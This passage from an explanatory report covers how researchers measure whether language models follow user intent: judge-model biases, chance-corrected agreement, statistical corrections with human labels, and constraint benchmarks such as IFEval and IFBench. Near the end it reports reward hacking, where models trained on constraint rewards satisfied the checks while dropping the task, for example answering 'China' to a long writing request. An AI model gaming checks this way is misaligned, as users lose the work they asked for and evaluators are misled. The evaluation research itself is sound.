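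Researchers can also show the judge a reference answer. In an early test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to math problems in 14 of 20 trials, even for some problems it could solve by itself. When it first solved each problem separately and then received its own solution as a reference, it failed in 3 of 20.

References written by people helped too, though not on every task. Lyu and colleagues report that these references raised GPT-4's agreement with raters from 59.4% to 62.6% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 66.2% to 67.9%. The Llama judge improved by 8 points on questions about a given passage but got worse by 3 on brainstorming, where many different answers can be good. In the client email example, a reference written by the user would show the judge that the deadline has to stay, while one written by a stranger might lead the judge to favor the stranger's guess about the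 supplier story.

As with human raters, the win rate depends on how ties are counted, which papers don't always state clearly. Lyu and colleagues describe a tie as a win in one place and as half a win in another.

### Choosing the comparison model

Comparing every model with every other requires many comparisons, so popular benchmarks compare them all with a single baseline. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of baseline matters. Five judge models compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of a newer version of ArenaHard, which took about 866,000 comparisons. The researchers then worked out how each judge would have ranked the models with each of the 22 as the only baseline.

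Each ranking was scored by its agreement with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Depending on the judge, the best baseline raised τ by 0.18 to 0.31 over the worst. Replacing the worst of the five judges with the best raised it by 0.18 when all pairs of models were compared. Papers usually justify their choice of judge at some length, and they should justify their choice of baseline at least as carefully.

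The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts can't show which of the other models is better. On average, only 45% of prompts separated two models when o3 was the baseline, compared with 61% for the weaker o3 Mini. A one-sided test needs 617 prompts that separate two models to detect a 55% win rate between them. That means about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 as the baseline and 1,010 with o3 Mini, both more than the benchmark's 750.

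Most intent-following claims don't need a third model as a baseline. If a paper claims that a new training method improves on an old one, the old model is the natural baseline, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing the two directly.

### Agreement with people

Researchers usually defend a judge by citing how often it agrees with people. The largest check of these agreement rates is a study by Norman and colleagues, who tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. They used three sets of response pairs. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labeled by human preference, JudgeBench has 350 labeled by whether the answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response.

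On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of comparisons. Some of this agreement would occur even if the judges guessed. Cohen's kappa removes it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51, and the table shows seven of them. Repeatability is the judge's agreement with itself on repeated runs, with 1 being perfect. Position bias is how far the share of wins for the response in one position departs from 50%.

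| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 5.7 points |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 2.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 12.5 points |
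| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 19.2 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 1.3 points |

Correcting for chance explains only part of the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.5. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to MT-Bench having three balanced labels (first response, second response, tie), but three equally common labels would lower chance agreement to a third and raise the kappa to 0.78.

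Ties probably explain the rest of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. The raw figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them. Zheng and colleagues reported GPT-4's agreement both ways on the same benchmark, and it was 85% without ties and 66% with them. If chance agreement is a third, 66% corresponds to a kappa of 0.49, close to what the 2026 judges scored. On these numbers, counting ties accounts for about 19 points of the gap and correcting for chance accounts for about 17. This split is only an estimate, because GPT-4 wasn't one of the 21 judges. RewardBench provides some support, because its labels have no ties and its kappas are close to what the two-label formula predicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 95.6% of the labels there, which implies a kappa of 0.91, and its reported kappa was 0.90.

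A kappa near 0.5 is also weaker evidence against the judges than it sounds, because they agreed with people roughly as much as people agreed with each other. In the 2023 data, two people agreed 63% of the time with ties included, which gives a kappa just under 0.45 by the same calculation. Those people were mostly graduate students judging answers to questions that the researchers had written, so even perfect agreement with them would not have shown what a user wanted.

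Agreement also depends on how different the two models are. For GPT-4, it rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. In a paper about a modest improvement in training, agreement is likely to be near the bottom of that range.

The judges' rankings changed a good deal between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. Some of this is noise, because the MT-Bench kappas of neighboring judges differ by less than 0.01 on average, but Llama's fall is too large to be explained that way. It was good at predicting which response people would like but bad at identifying which was correct, so it might work as a judge in a study of tone but fail badly in one about whether a summary is accurate.

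### What the benchmarks for judges reward

A high score on one of these benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean the judge understood the responses. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple programs to predict the benchmarks' labels from surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. The programs matched 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench and 62.4% of the labels on RewardBench, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

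RewardBench tries to keep long responses from having an advantage, but it seems to overcorrect, since always choosing the shorter response is right on 59.7% of its pairs. RM-Bench is less predictable because it includes each response in several styles and compares them in every combination. Surface features predict the correct choice on 54.7% of its pairs.

Public benchmarks can also leak into training data. According to earlier work cited by Lyu and colleagues, collections of real chats that developers use for training contain significant portions of AlpacaEval, a popular set of test prompts. Training on these chats can inflate a model's win rate on those prompts. Lyu's team keeps its own test prompts private and runs an open-weight judge locally, since sending the prompts to a company's judge would reveal them. Judges may also have been trained on the answers. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*,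 Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) say they can't rule this out for the public benchmark they used. They also cite a study in which models that gave the same irrelevant answer to every prompt reached high win rates.

### Judges that favor a position

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the 2026 study, with a score of 0.992, but it also picked the response in its favored position in about 69% of judgments. If researchers had always put the new model's response there, it would have won about 69% of comparisons against an equally good baseline, and repeating the test would have given the same wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same problem to a lesser degree. High repeatability is weak evidence of a judge's quality because it is easy to achieve when the judge runs with no randomness, as these did. Norman and colleagues limited or turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that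 normally use it, so their results may not hold for judges that reason first.

The best judge models rarely change their verdicts when the order of the two answers is reversed. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on fewer than 4% of MT-Bench pairs. By contrast, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four older families of open-weight models and found that 55.4% of verdicts changed. For Gemma 2, the figure was 78.8%.

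Ordinary carelessness can't explain a rate that high. Suppose a judge picks the response it rates higher with probability *p* each time, and its errors on the two readings are independent. The chance that the two verdicts conflict is

$$2p(1 - p) \le 0.5$$

which reaches its maximum when the judge is guessing. A judge that reverses itself more than half the time must be responding to the order itself.

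Judging both orders and counting reversals as ties removes the advantage of the favored position, but it also pulls the win rate toward 50%. If 40% of verdicts reverse and the new model wins 70% of the rest, its win rate is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50%, or 62%. A paper therefore has to report the reversal rate next to the win rate, or readers can't tell a small improvement from a large one measured by a judge that often reverses its verdicts.

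### Length

Judge models can favor a longer answer even when the extra text adds no information. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and added a reworded copy of each list. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in 2. Benchmark developers responded with statistical corrections for length. The best known is length-controlled AlpacaEval (2024), which estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' responses had been equally long.

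Length bias now looks much smaller. In the 2026 study by Norman and colleagues, the correlation between a difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length is now much less of a practical concern, but warn that they tested only one set of judging instructions.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) is less reassuring. It added harmless padding to responses and measured a length bias of about 13% for recent MiniMax models and 55% for the smallest Qwen3 model. The near-zero correlations are also a little hard to believe. If surface features predict two thirds of the human votes on MT-Bench, judges that agree with most of those votes should show some of the same pattern, unless length contributes little to those predictions.

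A judge that followed people's preferences would favor short answers to some requests and long answers to others, so having no length preference is not the right target for every task. In Lyu and colleagues' data, always picking the shorter response matched raters 65.6% of the time for questions about a passage but only 43.8% for brainstorming. For open factual questions, it matched them 61.6% of the time, more often than any of the judge models did and slightly more often than the raters matched one another.

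### Judges that favor their relatives

It is hard to show that a judge is biased toward its own responses, because the responses may be better. In 2023, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, but Zheng and colleagues had too little data to say whether this was bias.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) separates a judge model's preference for its own answers from the quality of those answers. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. To control for the answer's quality, the researchers compared the rank an answer received from the model that wrote it with the average rank the same answer received from the other seven.

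All eight models favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. In a ranking of eight, each place is one more win against seven rivals, so 1.22 places is equivalent to a win rate about 17 percentage points higher. Removing the list of grading criteria didn't eliminate the effect, and revealing who wrote each answer reduced it slightly. In simulated conversations with patients, the effect was about half as large.

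Part of this may come from repeated factual errors rather than favoritism in the usual sense. A model that has a medical fact wrong will probably include the error in its answer and then mark it correct as a judge, which would look the same in the data. The study covers only medicine, and the effect could be larger or smaller for writing tasks.

Judges also favor other models from their own family. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four model families compare responses from all four, but no judge evaluated its own responses. Qwen's judge gave Qwen responses 62.0% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%. For Yi, a weaker family, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%. Each family therefore got about 7.6 percentage points more from its own family's judge. A simpler method, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for others, made Qwen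 look heavily biased and Yi almost impartial because it didn't separate favoritism from differences in quality.

The lift ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families. Much of it was associated with familiarity, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge per token. The models are old, but the effect is in the same direction as in the newer medical study.

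When a developer uses an in-house judge to compare its new model with its old one, the judge is related to both, so some of its bias toward related models should cancel. The bias might not cancel if the developer trained the new model on the judge's outputs, because the new model would then write more like the judge. A judge from an unrelated developer is a safer choice.

### Replacing the judge or adding more

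Switching to a newer or larger judge doesn't reliably improve the measurement. Yang and colleagues had different judges assess the same responses. Going from the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on one benchmark of deliberately misleading pairs, but on another, accuracy went from 78% to 77%. Successive releases of MiniMax made no significant difference. A different model came first on each of the three benchmarks of paired responses. If a team replaces its judge between two papers, it has to rejudge the old model's responses with the new judge before comparing the win rates.

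Panels of judges are a popular remedy, but majority voting is less effective because the judges' errors are mostly not independent. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy on the misleading pairs from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Mixed panels may still reduce favoritism toward one model family if their makeup is balanced. Awuni and colleagues report that when one judge on a panel was related to one of the candidates, the outcome differed from that of a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

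### Whether a judge notices the change that matters

Most tests of judge models make a change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of the two responses, and check that the verdict stays the same. A judge that always gave the same verdict would pass all of these tests. For a claim about following user intent, it is at least as important to check that the verdict changes when a response no longer does what the user asked, such as when a requested deadline is removed from an email.

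Chen and colleagues tested how seven judges respond to two kinds of edits to sentences stating scientific claims. Some edits were harmless, such as reordering clauses. Others made a claim go further than its evidence, such as removing a hedge or widening the population it covered. Three people labeled the edits without knowing their purpose, and the researchers kept only those that most of the labelers read as intended. The judges then scored the sentences. For each judge, the researchers set the cutoff for a changed verdict so that at least 90% of the harmless edits left the verdict unchanged.

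On average, the judges' assessments stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits and changed after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to 56.1% of the meaningful edits. The judges as a group detected 38.3% of edits that made a claim cover more cases, 26.2% of those that stated it more strongly, and 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. These were small or inexpensive models scoring scientific claims, so the percentages don't carry over to stronger judges or to emails. But the edits resemble the one in the client email example, where changing "by Friday" to "whenever convenient" alters only a few words but defeats the purpose of the message.

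The study by Usami and colleagues is more closely related to instruction-following. They gave judge models pairs of identical answers, which should always produce a tie, and pairs in which one answer was better according to the benchmark. Two Qwen judges always rated identical answers as tied. But when one of them was instructed to be stricter, the share of pairs in which it picked the better answer fell from 82% to 59%, with ties counted as failures. In a larger test, another Qwen model passed the overall thresholds for both kinds of pair. Yet under the strict instructions, it picked the better answer in only 58 of the 154 cases that depended on following precise instructions. The overall results hid this low score in the category most relevant to a claim about intent.

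Researchers can run the same kind of check on their own judge before trusting its win rate. They could take 100 shortened emails that keep the deadline, delete the deadline from a copy of each, and count how often the judge prefers the complete version. A judge that picks the complete version only 60 times can't support a claim about unstated wishes, even if it agrees well with people on MT-Bench. If people also label a sample of the real comparisons, the researchers can estimate the judge's error rates and use them to correct the win rate.

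## Correcting a judge model's errors with human labels

A judge model's biases, like those of raters, don't average out over a larger test. To correct for them, researchers need a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labeled.

### How errors change a score

The simplest case is a judge that reads one response at a time and accepts or rejects it. Its sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of truly good responses it accepts, and its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of truly bad ones it rejects. If a share θ of a model's responses are truly good, the judge accepts a share

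$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0)$$

The success rate measured by a judge is the share of responses that are good and accepted plus the share that are bad but accepted. Suppose a model shortens 1,000 emails and does what the user wanted in 500 of them. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80 accepts 425 of the good emails and 100 of the bad ones, so the measured success rate is 52.5% instead of 50%.

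The size and direction of the error depend on how accurate the evaluated model is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. With the rates above, wrong answers marked right and right answers marked wrong cancel out only for a model that is right 57% of the time.

The error in a judge's score depends on the direction of its mistakes as well as their number. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge agreeing with people on 85% of responses can still put a score 15 points too high or too low if all its mistakes go in the same direction. Mistakes in opposite directions offset each other. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a judge to check whether the items that language models recommend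 exist in a catalog. The judge wrongly accepted 8 items and wrongly rejected 16, so its 24 mistakes moved the overall rate by only 4 points. They would have moved it by 12 if they had all gone in the same direction.

### Working back to the true rate

Solving the equation for θ gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to judge models. The numerator is the judge's score minus the share of bad responses it accepts. The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is how much more often the judge accepts a good response than a bad one. For the email judge, *J* is 0.85 − 0.20, or 0.65, and the formula turns the reported 52.5% back into 50%.

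A small *J* makes the estimate unstable because the formula divides any error in the numerator by *J*. A one-point error becomes about 1.5 points when *J* is 0.65 and 10 points when *J* is 0.1. A judge with a *J* of zero accepts good and bad responses equally often, so its score contains no information about the model.

The error rates are estimates, and a small calibration set can make them badly wrong. For film recommendations, the catalog study estimated the judge's specificity from only three labeled titles, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

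### A gain that doesn't exist

Suppose the developer trains a new model that also gets 50% of emails right, but whose bad emails are more polished. The judge's sensitivity is still 0.85, but its specificity falls to 0.65 because it accepts more of the bad emails. It therefore accepts 60% of the new model's emails.

| Correction | Old model | New model | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 60.0% | 7.5 points |
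| The old model's error rates for both | 50.0% | 61.5% | 11.5 points |
| Each model's own error rates | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 points |

Using the old model's error rates for both models makes the false gain larger. When the rates are the same, the *q*₀ terms in the numerators cancel, and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by *J*. A shared correction therefore always enlarges the raw difference and never changes its direction. This is the right adjustment if the judge has the same error rates on both models, because its random mistakes then shrink any real difference. If the raw difference comes from polish, dividing by *J* enlarges that false difference too.

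Human labels for the old model often exist already, so researchers may reuse them to correct the judge's scores for the new one. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the new responses are better or worse overall than the labeled ones, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. But preference training often changes a model's style, so those error rates may well change too.

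### Starting from the human labels

The alternative, called PPI++, starts with the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, developed it for any study that has a few real measurements and many machine predictions. For a judge model the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{test}} - \hat{p}_{\text{cal}})$$

Here *Ȳ* is the share of the calibration set that people accepted, and the two *p̂* terms are the shares the judge accepted in the large test set and in the calibration set. Suppose people accept 47% of 200 labeled emails, while the judge accepts 50% of the same emails and 52.5% of 1,000 others. The judge's higher rate on the other emails suggests that the labeled ones happened to be slightly worse than usual. If λ is 0.54, the estimate rises from 47% to about 48.4%.

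λ sets how much weight the judge gets. Researchers calculate it from how closely the judge's verdicts track the human labels, and a value of zero ignores the judge altogether. A poor judge therefore adds little, instead of dividing the result by a number near zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that with λ tuned this way, the method is essentially never worse than using the human labels alone. It does require that the labeled responses come from the same model and the same kind of prompts as the rest, so each new model needs its own labels.

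The next table compares the methods on the two email models, which are equally good. It assumes 1,000 judged emails per model and 200 human labels for each model that needs them. The margins come from standard variance formulas.

| Method | Human labels | Expected gain | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0 | 7.5 points | ±4.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | 200 | 11.5 points | ±6.9 |
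| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 400 | 0 points | ±16.2 |
| PPI++ | 400 | 0 points | ±8.3 |
| Human labels alone | 400 | 0 points | ±9.8 |

The two methods that show a false gain also have the narrowest margins of error, and a researcher using either would call the gain statistically significant. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections remove the bias but do worse than using the human labels alone. PPI++ improves on the human labels alone by about as much as adding 160 more labels would.

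*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the original, untuned PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. In the paper's simulations where the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

### Fiedler's tests of shared corrections

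Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, simulated a judge that was better at assessing one model than another, with a true difference of 5 points between the models. When the judge's *J* differed by only 0.05, the 95% intervals from a shared Rogan-Gladen correction missed the true difference too often. When *J* was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave an estimate further from the true difference than the raw scores did. PPI++, using human labels for each model's outputs, gave intervals that contained the true difference about 95% of the time throughout.

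Fiedler then used real answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler used the answer key in place of human labels. For the shared correction, Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, as if Gemma 3 were a new model with no labels yet.

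In biology, Gemma 3 was really ahead by 4.8 points. The table gives its estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
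| PPI++ | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

The raw scores already wrongly ranked Gemma 3 below Qwen, mainly because both judges accepted only 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers, compared with at least 97% of Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction then divided that error by Qwen's *J* of 0.38, which increased Gemma 3's false deficit from 13 points to 33. The corrected estimate of Gemma 3's accuracy was 24%, when the true figure was 77%.

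PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, and neither interval in the table contains the true value. Both estimates use the same random split of the questions into calibration and test sets, so one unlucky split could explain both misses.

On the biology questions, the judges' *J* was clearly lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, which was a warning against using a shared correction. On the math questions, the two models were practically tied, and the difference in *J* was small enough to be due to chance. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. So while Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, finding no significant difference in *J* isn't enough to justify using the same correction for both.

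Raw scores can also get the gap between models right by accident. On law questions, Mistral Large put the two models' accuracy at 72% and 70%, when they had answered 33% and 31% correctly. The gap was almost exactly right because the two errors, each about 39 points, happened to cancel.

These were small models answering exam questions, so the errors may be larger or smaller with strong judges or with emails, but the arithmetic behind the shared correction still applies.

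### Applying the correction to win rates

For a win rate, θ becomes the share of comparisons in which people prefer the new model. Sensitivity is how often the judge picks the new model when people do, and specificity is how often it picks the old model when people do. If people prefer each model equally often, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.65 will give the new model a 60% win rate.

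A direct comparison of two models has only one rate to correct, so one calibration set is enough. But error rates measured on an earlier pair of models may not apply to a new pair. Chen, Lu and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with people's votes on Chatbot Arena in matchups between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. The judge's *J* was 0.43 against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.31 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.14 against Qwen3-235B. Each figure is based on only 40 to 50 votes, so some of the variation is chance.

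Ties need separate treatment because the error equation allows only two outcomes. Lee and colleagues extend it to three or more, but researchers must then estimate more error rates, which requires more labels. PPI++ works on averages, so researchers can count a tie as half a win.

### How many labels it takes

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that a judge's bias toward polished responses can't be estimated from its comparisons alone when each response has its own unknown quality. If a polished response keeps winning, it may be good or the judge may favor polish, and both explanations predict the same verdicts. In the paper's tests, 26 times as many comparisons added no information. Researchers can estimate the bias by showing the judge plain and polished versions of the same content, or by collecting some trusted labels.

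The number of human labels needed depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and people's. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the best possible correction still requires a fraction 1 − ρ² of the labels needed for human evaluation alone. Human evaluation alone requires about 780 comparisons to distinguish a 55% win rate from 50%. If the judge agrees with people 85% of the time, regardless of which model they prefer, ρ is about 0.7 and the study still needs about 400 human comparisons. If agreement is 70%, as it was for GPT-4 on closely matched models, ρ is about 0.4 and the study needs about 650.

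Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Developers most want to test their best models, but they usually have no stronger judge for those, so the method saves the fewest labels there.

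Rogan-Gladen corrections usually need more labels. Lee and colleagues give an unusually easy example, in which about 200 are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. Their judge has a specificity of 0.7 and accepts 30% of responses, which is what it would accept if every response were bad. The estimate is therefore zero, and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same judge accepted 50% of responses, the correction would need nearly 900 labels, while an estimate from human labels alone would need about 340.

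A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85% for the Rogan-Gladen method to beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena votes. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier.

Correcting with too few labels can also make a judge's ranking of models less accurate. The ranking of six models from GPT-4.1's raw verdicts matched the human ranking in 86% of trials, but this fell to 46% after a correction based on labels for a tenth of the data. With 40% of the data labeled, correction raised the match rate from an uncorrected 61% to 75%.

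### Labels that miss the user's intent

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the labels come from raters who didn't write the prompts, a perfect correction recovers what the raters would have said about every response, including their mistakes about what users wanted.

The error equation applies to raters too. Suppose the old and new models each do what the user wanted in half of their emails. Raters accept 90% of these good emails from both models, 20% of the old model's bad emails, and 40% of the new model's bad emails, which are more polished. They therefore accept 55% of the old model's emails and 65% of the new model's. Correcting the judge to match these raters perfectly would still produce a 10-point gain, even though the new model follows user intent no better than the old one.

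In the catalog study, the labeling form also showed the judge's verdict. This pulls people's labels toward the judge's, so the correction is too small.

Researchers could use the same method to correct human raters' errors. Dorner and colleagues note that their results hold for any cheap substitute, such as crowdworkers in place of experts. The raters' labels could replace the judge's in the formula, and the people who wrote the prompts could label a random sample of the responses. For the client email, the user would say whether the shortened version kept everything that mattered.

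## Behavioral probes of stated and unstated requests

A behavioral probe records what a model did in a situation built to reveal whether it follows the user's intent, whereas raters, users and judge models give opinions of a response. Probes are easiest to build when the user stated a requirement that a program can check, such as a word limit, and much harder when the user left the requirement unsaid, as with the Friday deadline in the client email.

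### Requirements a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known test of this kind. Each of its 541 prompts combines an ordinary request with one to three instructions drawn from 25 types, such as writing more than 400 words, avoiding commas or ending with an exact phrase. The InstructGPT study used raters to judge whether responses broke the customer's constraints, whereas IFEval uses a short program that always gives the same result for the same response.

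Even these checks can go wrong. If a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the formatting marks make an exact comparison fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score and a loose one, which also accepts a response that passes after the program removes bold type, the first line or the last line. The loose score can wrongly accept a response that is slightly too long, because removing the first line may bring it within the limit.

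A paper can also count successes by instruction or by prompt. In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the individual instructions but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of prompts. According to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), 305 of the prompts contain one instruction, 179 contain two and 57 contain three. If GPT-4 had an independent 83.6% chance of following each one, it would satisfy a whole prompt this often:

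$$\frac{305(0.836) + 179(0.836)^2 + 57(0.836)^3}{541} \approx 0.764$$

That is almost exactly what happened. A paper that quotes 84% and another that quotes 77% may be describing the same model.

By 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained models on IFEval's 25 types of instruction without teaching them to follow other types. They built IFBench, which adds 58 new types of constraint to 300 real user prompts. One constraint requires two statements for every question in the response. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on it.

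Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints, so the drop isn't a clean measure of overfitting. Their training experiments are better evidence of it. A model trained on sentence limits between 20 and 40 did worse on limits between 1 and 20 than a model trained on the tested range. But some of the skill transfers. *VerIF* (2025) reports that training on five types of constraint also improved performance on most of the other types in IFEval, except those governing the response's language and its opening or closing words.

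IFBench scores are becoming less informative, as IFEval scores did. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* listed a top score of 83.3% in November 2026, for Grok 4.3. Models have improved since mid-2025, but developers have also had more than a year to train on similar constraints, and readers can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

These benchmarks also cover a narrow part of what people ask for. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) calls the prompts in both unrepresentative of deployed traffic and describes a replacement built from a company's own requests. The replacement's constraints lean toward structured data, such as requiring certain fields in a reply. About 33% of the sampled requests yielded checks that passed the quality filters, so the method gives no evidence about whether the model did what the person wanted in the other two thirds.

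### Passing every check and missing the purpose

Suppose the user asks for the client email in under 80 words and says it must mention Friday. "Send the form whenever you like, and have a lovely Friday!" passes checks for length and the word "Friday", but it loses the Friday deadline. A version that asks for the form "by the end of the working week" fails the word check even though it keeps the deadline.

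A careful researcher would notice such cases in a small test, but they become a serious problem when developers use the checks as a training reward. Pyatkin and colleagues did this with Tulu, an open model with eight billion parameters. The table shows its scores on the two constraint benchmarks, in percent, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares Tulu's responses to general prompts with those of a baseline model.

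| Tulu 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded for meeting constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewarded for constraints and general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training with the constraint reward alone made the model follow constraints much better but cut its win rate by more than a third. One prompt contained a math problem about the price of flowers and instructions to use certain keywords and highlight parts of the answer. An overtrained model repeatedly printed the keywords in bold and did not attempt the problem. Adding a reward model's score for the whole response recovered most of the lost win rate but lost about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. A paper could claim that the constraint training made Tulu better or worse at following instructions, depending on whether it reported only the first two columns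 or only the last.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, repeated this kind of training on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reward rose to its maximum while the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18. When asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appears more than four times, the model answered "China" and received full marks.

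The model's IFBench score rose by 16 points during this training. Its scores on two broader tests scored by judge models fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points, which could easily be noise. The shrinking answers are much stronger evidence that something had gone wrong.

Goldstein and colleagues' own benchmark tries to close the loophole by also checking content. The model drafts a document from an outline, and a judge model decides whether each section covers what the prompt asked for. This reintroduces the errors of judge models. In a sample with human labels, the judge accepted 221 of 227 good passages but also 45 of 78 bad ones, a specificity of only 42%. When it had to find the relevant passage in the full document, it accepted 68 of the 78 bad passages.

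The models' ranking depends on how the prompt arranges the instructions. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 when each instruction applied to a named section, the highest of the nine main models. When every instruction applied to the whole response, it averaged 0.71 and ranked fifth, while Kimi K3 ranked first with 0.84. Some of the low scores may come from impossible requests, since the generator doesn't check all of a task's constraints against one another.

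### Wishes the user never stated

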